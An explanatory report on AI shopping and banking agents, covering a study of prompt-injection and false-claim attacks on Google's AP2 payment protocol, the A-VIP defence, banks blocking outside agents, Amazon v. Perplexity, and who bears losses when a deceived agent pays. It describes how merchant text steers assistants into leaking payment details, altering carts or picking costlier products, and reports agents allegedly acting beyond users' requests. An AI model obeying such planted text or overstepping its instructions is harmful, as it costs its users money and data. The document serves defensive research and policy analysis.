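| Payment leak: the assistant retrieves another user's payment details | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 50 | 90% | 79–96% |
| Altered cart: the signed cart does not match the listing | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 50 | 56% | 42–69% |
| Costlier choice: the assistant recommends a more expensive product than the user needed | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 90 | 73.3% | 63–81% |

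The payment leak exposes a label such as "Mastercard ending in 4242", which is private but not enough to pay with. All the users were fictional. A merchant causes this leak and the user does nothing wrong, unlike in *Whispers of Wealth*, where a dishonest user tried something similar.

A cart is altered if the assistant has added an item that was not in the listing, changed a price, or produced a total that does not add up. Louck and colleagues counted a success only if the problem reached the signed cart, which is a stricter test than measuring a product's position in a list.

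A merchant can mislead an assistant into choosing a more expensive product even when every detail in the cart is correct. Suppose two pairs of headphones meet Maya's needs, one at $90 and one at $160. The merchant makes a false claim about stock, or about which model has replaced which, and her assistant recommends the $160 pair. The cart contains a real product at its listed price, but Maya would have bought the cheaper pair without the false claim.

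The three rates can't be ranked against each other because the 73.3% comes from a newer model than the other two. On Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the costlier-choice attack succeeded in only 23.3% of runs. The researchers had also reworded their attacks twice, and success rates over the three rounds rose from 32% to 60% to 90% for the payment leak and from 14% to 34% to 56% for the altered cart. The figures therefore describe a persistent attacker and inexpensive models with no added defence. They do not estimate how often shoppers meet such a merchant.

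### How much depends on the model

Louck and colleagues repeated the costlier-choice test on 17 Google models and one each from OpenAI and Anthropic. All 17 Google models were vulnerable, at rates from 23.3% to 73.3%.

| Model | Company | Recommended the costlier product |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Google | 73.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (preview) | Google | 67.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 61.9% |
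| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 41.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Google | 23.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1.2% |

Claude Opus 5's 1.2% failure rate amounts to one failure in about 80 runs, and the true rate could be as high as 6.5%. When the model didn't accept the merchant's claim, it declined to recommend the unfamiliar brand, asked the merchant about availability, or suggested a third product.

More capable models were not necessarily safer. Google's Pro models did much worse than the cheap Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 61.9% of the time after the researchers raised their limit on reply length. Under the original limit, the model had seemed to resist completely because its replies were cut off before it named a product.

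A shop or payment company would also struggle to choose a safe model by its maker. In tests of the payment leak, with 20 runs per model, one Google model leaked in 5% of runs and another in 95%. A protocol that many companies use can't depend on all of them choosing a model that rarely leaks, and an update could change how often a model leaks.

Two other systems where agents shop or choose services had the same weakness, though neither uses AP2's signed mandates. The false claim changed the agent's choice in 30 of 30 trials on one system and 29 of 30 on the other. Without the claim, neither system chose the more expensive option in any of 30 trials. The problem arises wherever an agent reads a merchant's text and chooses for someone else, so replacing AP2 with another payment protocol would not remove it.

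Google's consumer assistant rejected the false claim in all eight trials when the researchers pasted it into the chat. When the assistant fetched a web page containing the same claim, it recommended the more expensive product in all twelve trials. Three other claims succeeded in 7, 11 and 12 of 12 trials. A page without any false claim never changed the recommendation. These samples are small and nobody bought anything, but the contrast between pasted and fetched text is clear, and merchants' text normally reaches an assistant through web pages.

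### Why a false claim is harder to refuse than an instruction

The payment leak and the altered cart both relied on ordinary prompt injection. Product descriptions should not contain instructions for an assistant, so a model trained to ignore planted instructions can refuse them without knowing anything about the product.

A claim about stock contains no instruction, and it is information a shopping assistant should look for. If the cheaper headphones really were unavailable, recommending the $160 pair might be good service. The assistant reasons sensibly from a false premise, as ChatGPT did when it repeated the claims of the copied shoe shops. To avoid the mistake, the assistant has to suspect the merchant of lying about its own products, even though the merchant usually knows them best.

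The measurements fit this explanation. Recent Claude Opus models followed an instruction in the merchant's text to promote a product in 3% to 4% of 90 scenarios, while two Grok models from xAI followed it in 52% and 59%. When the text made a false factual claim instead, 27 models from six companies acted on it in 71.8% of trials. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the instruction in 7 of 90 scenarios (8%) but acted on the false claim in 9 of 32 (28%). The two sets of scenarios differ, so the comparison is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

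Some models can resist false claims too. Claude Opus 5 accepted none of the 32 in this test, and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, accepted one. Louck and colleagues conclude that developers could train models to treat a merchant's claims as something to verify. That would help most when the assistant can check an independent source, such as the manufacturer's website for a discontinued product. An assistant checking the stock in one shop's warehouse may have no source except the merchant who made the false claim.

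### AP2's answer is to limit the damage

AP2's designers consider prompt injection impossible to prevent for now, so they aim to contain its effects. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* lists poor purchase decisions among the threats. It argues that checking a purchase against the signed limits keeps the worst financial and logical effects of a bad choice "strictly bounded".

This is a reasonable goal, and Louck and colleagues' own data partly support it. Their main tests used Google's sample agent for purchases with the user present, which sets no limits. The sample agent for purchases in the user's absence sets a list of permitted payees and a maximum amount. The researchers applied those two limits to manipulated purchases from 27 models:

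| What the merchant's text changed | Purchases | Effect of the limits |
|---|---|---|
| The recipient of the payment | 634 | The payee list rejected all of them |
| The price, raised from $349 to $401.35 | 534 | A maximum at the listed price rejected all of them |
| An extra item, with the total unchanged | 597 | The maximum accepted all of them |
| The product, in favour of a costlier one | 567 | A tight maximum rejected all of them, but a generous one would not |

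This was calculated from earlier results. Nobody has yet run a live test of whether false claims can steer the agent that buys while the user is away.

A limit bounds the loss, but the bound can be loose. If Maya sets a maximum of *M* and the cheapest suitable product costs *p*, a merchant can make her overpay by as much as

*M* − *p*

without breaking the limit. With a $200 maximum and $90 headphones, that is $110. If the product is useless to her and she can't return it, she may lose the full $200.

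Louck and colleagues argue that the limits also leave gaps. The sample agent for purchases with the user present leaves the list of limits empty, and AP2's software treats an empty list as meeting the limits. This criticism is only partly fair, because in that mode AP2 relies on the user to approve the finished cart. Maya would probably notice a strange item, but she might not realise that her assistant had rejected a cheaper pair of headphones because of a lie.

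The payment leak exposes a clearer gap. No signed limit can apply when the assistant looks up payment methods, because no cart or mandate exists yet.

Limits on items are also weak because AP2 relies on the merchant to check them, and a dishonest merchant could skip the check. The signed documents would still be useful evidence in a dispute, but by then Maya would have paid.

The researchers reported the payment leak to Google's vulnerability reward programme. Google accepted it as a bug of moderate severity and assigned it to an engineer. When the paper appeared, the usual 90-day disclosure period had passed and the leak still worked on the current reference code. The fix was waiting for a change elsewhere, and Google was still reviewing the findings about costlier choices and false claims.

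A "moderate" rating seems fair for a leak of card labels in sample code, especially since ordinary software can fix it. *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (Louck, 2026) lists 14 flaws in AP2's reference code that ordinary software can also fix and that can be exploited whatever model the agent uses. The review of false claims will be more revealing because Google has to decide whether a choice based on such claims, but within the user's limits, counts as a fault in AP2.

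### What A-VIP blocks

Louck and colleagues designed a defence called A-VIP (AP2 Verified-Intent Protection). It uses ordinary code to check whether each step towards payment stays within what the user authorised, without trying to decide whether a merchant's text is honest. The checks need no extra language model and add roughly 20 milliseconds to a purchase.

A-VIP prevents the payment leak by not letting the assistant name the account. The wallet identifies the account from the login session and issues a single-use token for one cart at one merchant, so a misled assistant cannot request a stranger's card. This treats the assistant as a confused deputy, whose authority to look up payment details should cover only its own user. A simpler check that the account belongs to the logged-in user would also stop the leak, but A-VIP's token also prevents anyone from using the permission at another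 merchant or for another cart.

For altered carts, A-VIP records each product and price when the merchant displays them. It later accepts the signed cart only if:

- every line matches a product and price in the record
- the quantity is no greater than the user requested
- the currency is the one the merchant displayed
- the total equals the sum of the lines

The payment must also go to the merchant that displayed the product. If Maya's shop displays a shirt at $28 and then puts it in the cart at $34, the cart fails. It also fails if the shop adds socks it never displayed, even if they are free. A delivery charge passes if it is a separate line that the shop displayed or Maya authorised.

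These checks caught all seven kinds of altered cart in the study. They do not depend on the attacker's wording, so attackers cannot evade them by rephrasing. A-VIP's optional text scanner is much weaker. Attackers who could see its verdicts and try again got 79% of their cart-altering instructions past it.

The paper reports no false alarms from the cart checks. This is mostly a result of the design, since a legitimate cart should match its own listing, and data from real shops may be messier than the test data. The checks also need a reliable record of the listing. A-VIP assumes that an honest assistant makes this record, but AP2 treats the assistant as a potential attacker, so ordinary code outside the language model should make it instead. Wallets and payment processors would also have to adopt the new tokens. So far, the evidence comes from the team that designed both the attacks and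 the defence.

### Why A-VIP has to ask the user about a costlier choice

The cart checks rejected none of the 68 carts that resulted from successful costlier-choice attacks. The checks worked as intended, because each cart contained a displayed product at its displayed price. The lie about the cheaper product does not appear in the signed documents. No check on the cart could establish whether Maya would prefer the $160 headphones, as some buyers would.

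Only the price gives any sign of the manipulation. If Maya has not stated a budget, A-VIP compares the chosen product with the cheapest one that meets her request and asks her to confirm any extra spending. All 68 manipulated carts triggered this question, but so did all 16 legitimate requests in which the more expensive product was the right one and the user had given no budget. Because the rule applies to every more expensive purchase, Maya can't use it to identify which ones resulted from a lie.

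The question helps only if she reads it and has the right information. "Approve $160?" gives her little information, but showing the $90 pair beside it gives her a reason to check the merchant's claim, though she may still believe it. The rule also doesn't trigger a question if the merchant steers her to a worse product at the lowest price. The assistant first has to identify the cheapest suitable product, which is easy for a particular model of shoe but much harder for "a nice present for my sister".

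Stating a budget stops the questions, and none of eight legitimate requests with a budget triggered one. Louck and colleagues say that this does not reduce the protection, but under their rule, a purchase within the budget needs no confirmation. With a $200 budget, the merchant could steer Maya from the $90 headphones to the $160 pair without A-VIP asking her to confirm. A $100 budget would prevent that, but to set it, she would need to know roughly what suitable headphones cost before her assistant looked.

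## AI agents in US bank accounts

A budget limits what a misled shopping assistant can spend, but anyone who logs in with a customer's bank password can read statements, add a payee and send money. In the autumn of 2026, large US banks began blocking AI assistants that logged in with customers' passwords. The dispute that followed was partly about security and partly about whether the customer or the bank decides who may act in an account.

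### Six banks warn about shopping agents

On 22 September, six banks published principles for *agentic commerce*, meaning purchases that agents make for people. Two of the banks, Bank of America and Capital One, are American, and the others are NatWest, ING, New Zealand's ASB Bank and Commonwealth Bank of Australia. The banks said that customers were enthusiastic but that the technology was advancing faster than industry standards and consumer protections, according to a Reuters story in The Express Tribune, *Int'l banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks* (2026). Customers worried that an agent would buy the wrong thing, spend too much or lose their money to fraud, and they did not know who would help them if that happened.

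The risks the banks described include agents asking for card details and typing them straight into websites, and agents steering people towards payment methods with weaker protections. The second would hurt customers, but the banks also have a commercial interest in preventing it, since they earn fees when people pay by card.

The banks want companies to disclose when an agent takes part in a transaction and to explain more about how agents make decisions. They also want an auditable record of what the customer asked for, what authority the customer granted, and what happened before and after payment, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (2026). The request for a record goes further than AP2, which has no rule for keeping the customer's original request. Such a record would help in a dispute like the one over the shirt that the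 agent was told to find but not buy.

These were non-binding proposals for discussion with policymakers. Pizzolato (2026), in *Are banks falling behind on agentic commerce standards?*, pointed out that financial technology and payment companies were already pressing ahead with agents.

### Dimon's warning and the October restrictions

Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, took a harder line on 13 October, telling investors that the bank would not let in "just any outside agent" because this was too risky for clients and the bank (Hong, 2026, *'You don't want rogue agents'*). A spokesperson clarified that JPMorgan blocks any outside agent that it detects using a customer's login details, but supports *open banking*, in which a customer authorises the bank to share data with another company's app through a controlled connection.

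Dimon also warned that responsibility for misuse could shift to customers once they give an agent access to their accounts, according to a social media summary relayed in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Jamie Dimon warns AI agents accessing bank accounts shift liability to customers* (2026). Even if this second-hand account is accurate, a chief executive's warning does not settle what a bank legally owes its customers. Regulators are examining whether banks' liability policies on agents are unfair, according to PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026).

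Within a week, Citigroup, Bank of America and the broker Charles Schwab also said outside agents could not move customers' money. Schwab was blocking Meta's Muse dozens of times a week, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026). All four companies still let authorised services read balances, and Bank of America was drafting liability rules with agent developers.

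### What Axios reported

On 22 October, Mills (2026) reported for Axios in *Scoop* that major US banks were detecting "unauthorized" agents inside customer accounts. In most of these cases, the customer had given the agent permission and a password. The agents were still unauthorised because most banks require people to log in to their own accounts. Maya could therefore break her bank's rules by asking her assistant to check her balance, even if it gave her the answer she wanted.

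More seriously, according to the report, some agents also appeared to take actions their users had not requested, and some contacted call centres. Muse and Grok Bot make calls as a normal part of their service, so a phone call is not misconduct in itself. An agent acting in a bank account without instructions would be much more worrying.

Both claims come from people Mills does not name. The article does not give the number of accounts, identify an agent or describe a customer who lost money. Reuters could not immediately verify the detections, according to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026). The claims are plausible, because agents overstep their instructions in laboratory tests, but they are weak evidence of how often agents do so in real accounts.

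A Morgan Stanley spokesperson denied part of the story, saying the bank had not observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms". Mills's sources said the bank had begun blocking outside agents. Both statements can be true, because a bank may block agents as a precaution, or because customers' agents are breaking its terms while doing only what the customers want.

### Four situations behind one login

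Suppose Maya's bank receives an order to send $2,400 to a new payee. Someone has logged in with her password, and there are four possible explanations:

| Who logged in | Did Maya want the payment? | Do the bank's terms allow the login? |
|---|---|---|
| Maya | Yes | Yes |
| Her assistant, which she told to pay the deposit on a new boiler | Yes | No |
| Her assistant, which she told only to check whether she could afford the deposit | No | No |
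| A thief who stole her password | No | No |

If the bank relies on the password alone, it will send the money in all four cases. If it could enforce its terms perfectly, it would also stop the second payment, which Maya wanted.

A password shows that whoever logged in knows it. A one-time code adds little if the bank sends it to an inbox that the assistant can read. The bank can look for other signs, such as an unfamiliar device, a data centre's internet address, or clicks too fast for a person. These signs must sometimes be enough to identify software, since Schwab has often blocked Muse. But an assistant that works inside Maya's own browser uses her device and internet address, so it can look much like her.

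Even a perfect software detector could only distinguish Maya herself from the other cases, and it could not reliably distinguish her from a thief who types. It could not tell whether her assistant had followed her instructions or exceeded them, because that depends on what Maya told the assistant, and the bank never receives that conversation. One bank executive told Mills they struggled to tell agents apart and to know whether a customer had authorised an agent or the agent had gained access on its own.

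This also makes the claims about disobedient agents hard to check. A bank may suspect that an agent made an odd transfer on its own, but the customer may have asked for it. The bank could also miss an agent that moved money against instructions if the payment looked ordinary.

Banks can still examine the payment itself, as American Express did when it stopped the $4,500 charge from the false airline agent. This works best when a payment differs from the customer's usual ones. A boiler deposit to a new payee also looks unusual, so the bank would probably have to ask Maya about it anyway.

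### Passwords, limited tokens and read-only access

Banks would have less to guess if an assistant used its own access token instead of Maya's password.

| | Shared password | Token for limited payments | Read-only token |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the assistant can do | Nearly everything Maya can do online | For example, pay approved payees up to $200 | See balances and transactions |
| What the bank can verify | Someone knows the password | Maya approved this connection, and each payment is within its limits | Maya approved this connection, and it cannot move money |
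| What the bank cannot verify | Who is using the account, or for whom | Whether she wanted a particular payment within the limits | What the assistant does with the data |
| How Maya ends the access | She changes her password | She cancels the token | She cancels the token |

With a token, the assistant's orders reach the bank separately from Maya's, so the bank no longer has to work out from clicks and internet addresses who is acting. If the token had a $200 limit, the bank would also automatically reject the $2,400 payment. The limit would apply to a thief who stole the token, but not to one who had the password.

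The bank still could not tell whether an assistant that stayed within the limit was following Maya's instructions, so it would pay a plumber's bill that she was disputing. Limits only reduce how much money such a mistake costs.

Read-only access avoids that problem by not allowing payments. Mills reports that most banks have authorised or are moving towards it, and that they already grant it to budgeting apps such as Quicken. But bank records reveal a great deal about a person, and the assistants in ConVerse often gave away private details. If Maya cancels the token, the bank can stop sending new data, but it cannot retrieve what the assistant has already passed on.

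Many read-only connections run through an intermediary. Muse users connect their accounts through Plaid, a company that links apps to banks, to share balances, transactions and investment holdings. The bank then depends on the intermediary to check which apps receive the data. According to PYMNTS's *Plaid Gives Sierra’s AI Agents Live Access to Bank Accounts* (2026), Plaid's arrangement with Sierra, which makes customer-service agents, lets an agent ask for the connection during a conversation. This is convenient, but Maya should check that the request comes from the company she thinks she is talking to. The fake login page in Walston's demonstration also appeared when the user expected to log in.

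An assistant can also prepare a transaction for the customer to approve, a middle option between only reading account data and making payments. The German company Scalable Capital opened its investment platform to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok in August on roughly these terms. According to Hong, the assistants could analyse a portfolio and place trades if the user approved each one, but they could not make payments or withdraw money.

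An approval request in her bank's app would let Maya approve or refuse the $2,400 deposit herself, whoever had started the payment. But this fails if the assistant has her password and can approve the request as well. Better controls therefore require ending password sharing, which is the strongest part of the banks' position.

### The customer's choice and the bank's refusal

The first argument for letting customers choose is that the money is theirs. A person who finds online banking difficult, or who never gets round to moving savings to a better account, might gain a lot from an assistant. Many people already want this kind of help. In a PYMNTS survey, 37% of the heaviest AI users treated AI as their main tool for managing their finances. The six banks themselves said that consumers should be free to choose which AI shopping services they use, although this does not necessarily mean that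 those services should have access to bank accounts.

Banks also stand to lose money if assistants serve their customers well, because banks profit from deposits that earn little interest and an assistant could move those deposits wherever the rate is highest. The consultancy McKinsey estimates that £700 billion could leave low-interest accounts in the UK, according to The Business Index's *Jamie Dimon Warns Savers Off the AI Bots That Threaten Bank Profits* (2026). JPMorgan is building its own tool, Smart Cash, to move customers' spare cash, and Schwab is introducing an assistant called Charley. A bank that blocks competing agents while offering its own will probably face some suspicion about its motives.

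The banks mainly argue that they cannot yet judge what an outside agent is doing and that a mistaken transfer may be hard to recover. Prompt injection could also cause an assistant to use its access against its user. At an event in Chicago, Dimon said people assume an AI will act properly for them when it may not, according to the Korean article *AI가 고객 계좌에 멋대로 접속⋯美은행 '비상'* (김, 2026).

Other arguments for blocking are less convincing. Hong cites a security group's account of three AI agents that allegedly breached at least 27 organisations and took more than 600,000 card records. Those agents worked for criminals, so the case supports stronger defences against intruders but is weak evidence about assistants that customers choose. Kim also reports an economist's warning that agents could cause a bank run by moving many customers' deposits to better-paying accounts at once. That might threaten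 a bank's stability, but the agents would be doing what their users wanted. Regulators have reason to plan for faster withdrawals, but the risk of a run does not justify telling an individual customer that an agent is unsafe.

On balance, the banks have a good case for immediately refusing shared passwords. Their case for refusing all payments by outside agents is weaker, and should weaken further as limited tokens and separate approval become available. Several executives told Mills they recognised the need for a middle ground.

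### Amazon v. Perplexity

A US court case deals with the same conflict between a user's permission and a website's. Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet with an assistant that can shop for its user. When someone asks it to find an item on Amazon, the assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site, according to The Fashion Law's *Can Companies Use Anti-Hacking Laws to Stop AI Shopping Agents?*

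Although the users had agreed to this, Amazon had told Perplexity before Comet's release that its AI products were not authorised to use the store. Perplexity declined to label the assistant's web traffic in a way that would have let Amazon identify and block it, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. Perplexity responded that Amazon was trying to suppress a competing product that undermined Amazon's advertising.

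In March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon's systems, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). She relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 decision which, according to Mondaq, held that a website can revoke another company's access even when users have willingly shared their login details. On this view, Perplexity needed permission from both the user and Amazon but had only the user's.

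The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused Chesney's order and then overturned it on 4 August. It held that when a customer gives the assistant a task on Amazon, "the user", not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). If Perplexity did not access the site, it did not need Amazon's permission under that law. The judges added that a ban "would impair consumer choice", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026). The digital rights group EFF, which had filed a brief in the case, called the court's conclusion legally and technically correct because users operate the tool.

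Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, calling the assistant "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026), so Perplexity's assistant can keep shopping on Amazon for its users. The ruling concerned only a temporary ban and did not decide the lawsuit.

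Amazon's case against Perplexity helps banks less than it did in March, but it does not force them to admit agents. The appeals court decided that Amazon was unlikely to win under anti-hacking law. It did not give customers a right to use any agent they like, and a bank can still block an agent with its own software or forbid password sharing in its terms. Mealey's *9th Circuit Vacates Injunction In Amazon Suit Against Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court also noted limits to its holding. An assistant that stores Maya's password and logs in from its maker's own computers might be closer to *Power Ventures* than one that runs in her browser.

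A bank might also use the ruling against Maya, arguing that if she is the one who accesses the account when her assistant does, she also made the assistant's payments. Anti-hacking law does not settle that argument, because separate rules govern who bears the loss from a payment.

### Routes opened since October

Since the October restrictions, companies have opened several approved connections, mostly for reading data. On 23 October, TD Bank's US business announced a partnership with Akoya, a data network, to connect financial apps through secure APIs, according to PYMNTS's *TD Bank Taps Akoya to Power Secure Open Banking API Access* (2026). The announcement was about financial apps in general, so it is not evidence that TD will accept payments from agents. In November, an assistant named Instinct gained read-only access to US users' accounts through Plaid, according to PYMNTS's *Plaid Powers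 Instinct AI Assistant’s Ability to Have Personalized Financial Conversations* (2026).

Other banks became stricter. Royal Bank of Canada decided to block outside personal agents from its online banking because of fraud risks, according to PYMNTS's *RBC Blocks Third-Party Personal AI Agents Over Fraud Risks* (2026). According to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026), JPMorgan extended its restrictions to shopping and by 13 November was blocking purchases by agents whose users had given them a credit card number, while agents were already using cards from Bank of America, Capital One and Citigroup.

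The payments company Stripe lets agents make purchases with a single-use virtual card instead of a shared card number, so a thief who copied the number after a purchase could not use it. Merchants complain that these count as commercial cards and cost them more to accept. The cards also work only for purchases, so Maya could not use one to move her savings.

Yang reports in *How Smaller Banks Are Giving Agents Access to Accounts* that some smaller banks have gone further and are letting agents into accounts. For now, Maya's bank largely determines what her assistant may do with her money. If it refuses agents, she can move to one that accepts them, but she should first find out what limits the new bank lets her set and whether it asks her before a payment goes out.

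Meta and Sierra are working on a more general solution, a protocol nicknamed Poppy that would let a personal agent identify itself to a company and obtain the customer's permission. This would make honest agents easier to recognise. But developers have little reason to identify their agents if banks block every agent that identifies itself. The same problem arises with assistants that tell a call centre they are AI.

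## Who bears the loss when a deceived agent pays

In the RUSI commentary, Arzu Abbasova imagines a very small business that lets an AI agent pay routine invoices below £1,000. A fraudster emails an invoice containing hidden text with new bank details. The agent follows the hidden text and pays the fraudster. The owner has not clicked on a bad link or approved the payment.

Suppose a business's agent pays a fake £900 invoice that imitates a real bill from a timber merchant. The business has lost £900 and still owes the merchant the same amount. The fraudster has probably disappeared, so the owner asks the bank for a refund. UK rules offer one route to a refund for payments the customer did not authorise and another for payments the customer was tricked into authorising, but the agent's payment may not qualify for either.

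### Did the owner consent?

The Payment Services Regulations 2017 govern the first route. Under regulation 76, *Payment service provider's liability for unauthorised payment transactions*, the bank must "refund the amount of the unauthorised payment transaction". The bank must normally do this by the end of the next business day, so this route is better for the owner if it is available.

Under Regulation 67, in the part of the law headed *Rights and Obligations in Relation to the Provision of Payment Services*, a payment counts as authorised "only if the payer has given its consent". The payer can consent in advance and to a series of payments, so an owner who tells an agent to pay the bills may have consented to payments they never saw.

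The bank would argue that the owner chose the agent, gave it access and set a limit, and that £900 is within that limit. It could add that consent obtained by a trick still counts. In *Philipp v Barclays* (2023), the UK Supreme Court held that a bank had no duty to refuse the clear instructions of a customer whom fraudsters had deceived into sending them £700,000. If a deceived customer can authorise a payment, then arguably so can a deceived agent acting with its owner's permission.

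The owner's best reply is that the payment fell outside the permission they gave. Abbasova points out that authority to pay existing suppliers at verified bank details is different from authority to choose who gets paid. An owner who gave only the first kind never consented to a payment to a new account. *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* (2026), an article from the UK law firm Ashfords, similarly argues that what matters is whether the agent acted within the substance of its authority, since a bad payment can pass every technical check. This argument is strong if the owner approved a list of accounts, but much weaker if the instruction was just "pay invoices below £1,000".

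The owner would also need evidence. Under regulation 75, the bank's record that someone used the right login is not necessarily enough to prove that the owner authorised the payment. But if the owner set the limits only in a conversation with the agent, the bank never saw them. A signed mandate like those in AP2 would help show what they were.

Who bears the loss also depends on how the agent accessed the account. Consent must take the form agreed with the bank, so an owner whose agent logged in with a shared password could argue that there was no valid consent. That argument is risky because a customer who fails to keep login details safe, deliberately or through gross negligence, can lose the right to a refund. The owner is in a better position if the agent's company is a licensed payment initiation service, a business that may start payments from a customer's bank account. The bank must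 then refund an unauthorised payment first, and can recover the money from that company if the company was at fault.

### Did the fraudster deceive a consumer?

The second route, in place since October 2024, covers *authorised push payment* (APP) fraud, in which a fraudster tricks someone into sending a bank transfer. Under the Payment Systems Regulator's *Specific Direction 20* (2024), the sending bank "must reimburse the victim in full", with some exceptions.

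The invoice payment meets most of the conditions. "Consumer" includes a business with fewer than ten staff and either annual turnover or a balance sheet of no more than €2 million. The money must move between UK accounts through Faster Payments, the system that carries most such transfers. The recipient must also be someone the customer did not intend to pay, which is true here.

The difficulty is that the definition of the scam requires a fraudster to "manipulate, deceive or persuade a consumer into transferring funds", and in Abbasova's example the fraudster manipulated only the software.

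The word "explicit" could also cause trouble, because the direction defines authorisation as "explicit consent", whereas regulation 67 requires only consent. A bank could try to refuse both claims by arguing that the owner's general permission authorised the payment under the regulations but was not explicit enough to make it an APP payment. The wording leaves room for this argument, though it is unattractive and a court or ombudsman might reject it.

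There is a good case for covering the invoice anyway. A business can be deceived only through whoever handles its bills. If a bookkeeper had believed the false invoice, few people would doubt that the fraudster had deceived the business, even if the owner never saw it. The agent was doing the bookkeeper's job. Covering the invoice would also serve the regulator's aim of giving the payments industry a reason to invest in fraud prevention. The receiving bank normally pays half of each refund, and it provided the fraudster's account whether the fraudster deceived a person or a program.

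The literal reading also has some support. The Fraud Act 2006 covers false statements submitted to a machine, with or without human involvement. The reimbursement rules contain no similar wording, so a bank could argue that they cover only the deception of people. Under the rules, customers are also expected to be careful. Take Five's *Reimbursement*, a page from a UK anti-fraud campaign, tells customers to follow their bank's warnings and report fraud promptly. If only the agent read the bank's warning, it is unclear whether the owner ignored it. A bank can refuse a claim on this ground only if the customer was grossly negligent.

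The second route fits the facts better. The owner lost money by trusting a false invoice, which is the kind of loss the scheme was meant to cover, and did not want to deny telling the agent to pay bills. But the owner would have to persuade the bank, or the Financial Ombudsman Service if the bank refused, to read "a consumer" broadly.

The choice of route greatly affects the result. Equals Money, a payment company, deducts an excess of £100 from each APP claim and pays at most £85,000.

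| Treatment of the £900 payment | Refund | Loss to the business |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised payment | £900 | £0 |
| APP fraud, with a £100 excess | £800 | £100 |
| Neither | £0 | £900 |

If the owner had read the invoice, believed it and paid it personally, the business would probably have got £800 back. By delegating the job, the business may have lost that protection. In the scheme's first ten months, victims recovered 88% of the money lost to scams it covers, according to a joint response by the Financial Conduct Authority and Payment Systems Regulator.

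Pay.UK, which operates Faster Payments, issued version 4.0 of its *FPS Reimbursement Rules Schedule 4* (2026) in May. Seven months later, Abbasova wrote that the rules still did not make clear what happens when the target of the deception is software.

### Proposals in the UK and the EU

In July 2026, HM Treasury's *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* acknowledged that the 2017 regulations predate AI agents. It asked whether the rules on authentication, consent and liability for unauthorised payments needed updating, but did not propose an answer. The question doesn't mention APP reimbursement, so a reform that followed it closely could clarify the rules on unauthorised payments and leave those on APP reimbursement unchanged.

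The consultation closed on 6 October, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Modernising Payment Services Regulation HM Treasury Consultation*. The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail* lists the government's response as due in the last quarter of the year.

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial regulator, said in March that it would consider whether agents' payments needed new or different rules, Payment Expert (2026) reported. In July it published *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026), led by its executive director Sheldon Mills. According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, the review recommended that the FCA lead work on a trusted framework for authorising and identifying agents. Such a framework would help a bank recognise the business's agent, but it would not settle who pays for the mistake in Abbasova's example, where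 the agent was genuine.

Banks may now delay a payment by up to 72 hours if they have reasonable grounds to suspect APP fraud and need time to contact the customer. A first payment to a new account could justify a call, which could prevent the loss altogether if the bank reaches the customer and not the agent.

Ashfords explains why a simple rule would be hard to write. Few people would trust agents if customers bore every loss that was technically within an agent's permission, but useful services might become too expensive to run if providers paid for every result a customer did not expect. A sensible compromise would depend on how clear the agent's limits were and what safeguards each company had in place. In the invoice case, this compromise would favour the owner if the agent's maker had offered no way to restrict payments to known accounts.

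HM Treasury notes that the EU has provisionally agreed on new payment laws. Under the deal, banks will have to refund customers deceived by someone posing as their bank, and will be liable if they fail to operate the required fraud checks. The fraudster in Abbasova's example posed as a supplier, so the impersonation rule would not have helped even a human victim. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. But it compensates individuals for injury, damaged property and lost data, and does not cover money that an agent sent to the wrong account.

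### The same payment in the United States

An American business with the same problem would have less protection. Regulation E, the main federal rule on electronic payments from bank accounts, covers only accounts held mainly for personal, family or household purposes. State laws based on Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code govern most bank transfers by businesses. Under Article 4A, a customer is responsible for a payment order if it "authorized the order or is otherwise bound by it under the law of agency".

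An unauthorised payment order can count as the customer's if the bank followed a commercially reasonable security procedure that the two had agreed on. An agent using a business customer's own access would pass the procedure's checks. The business could shift the loss back to the bank by proving that the order came neither from anyone it had entrusted with payments nor through access obtained from it. That would be hard to prove if the business had set up the agent to make payments.

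Suppose Maya's assistant pays a false $900 invoice from her personal account. Regulation E applies and limits her liability for unauthorised transfers, often to $50 if she quickly reports a lost or stolen card or code. But a transfer is not unauthorised if the person who made it "was furnished the access device" (the card, code or other means of access) by the customer. Under the official commentary, if Maya gives someone access and that person exceeds their authority, she is "fully liable" until she tells the bank that the person may no longer make transfers.

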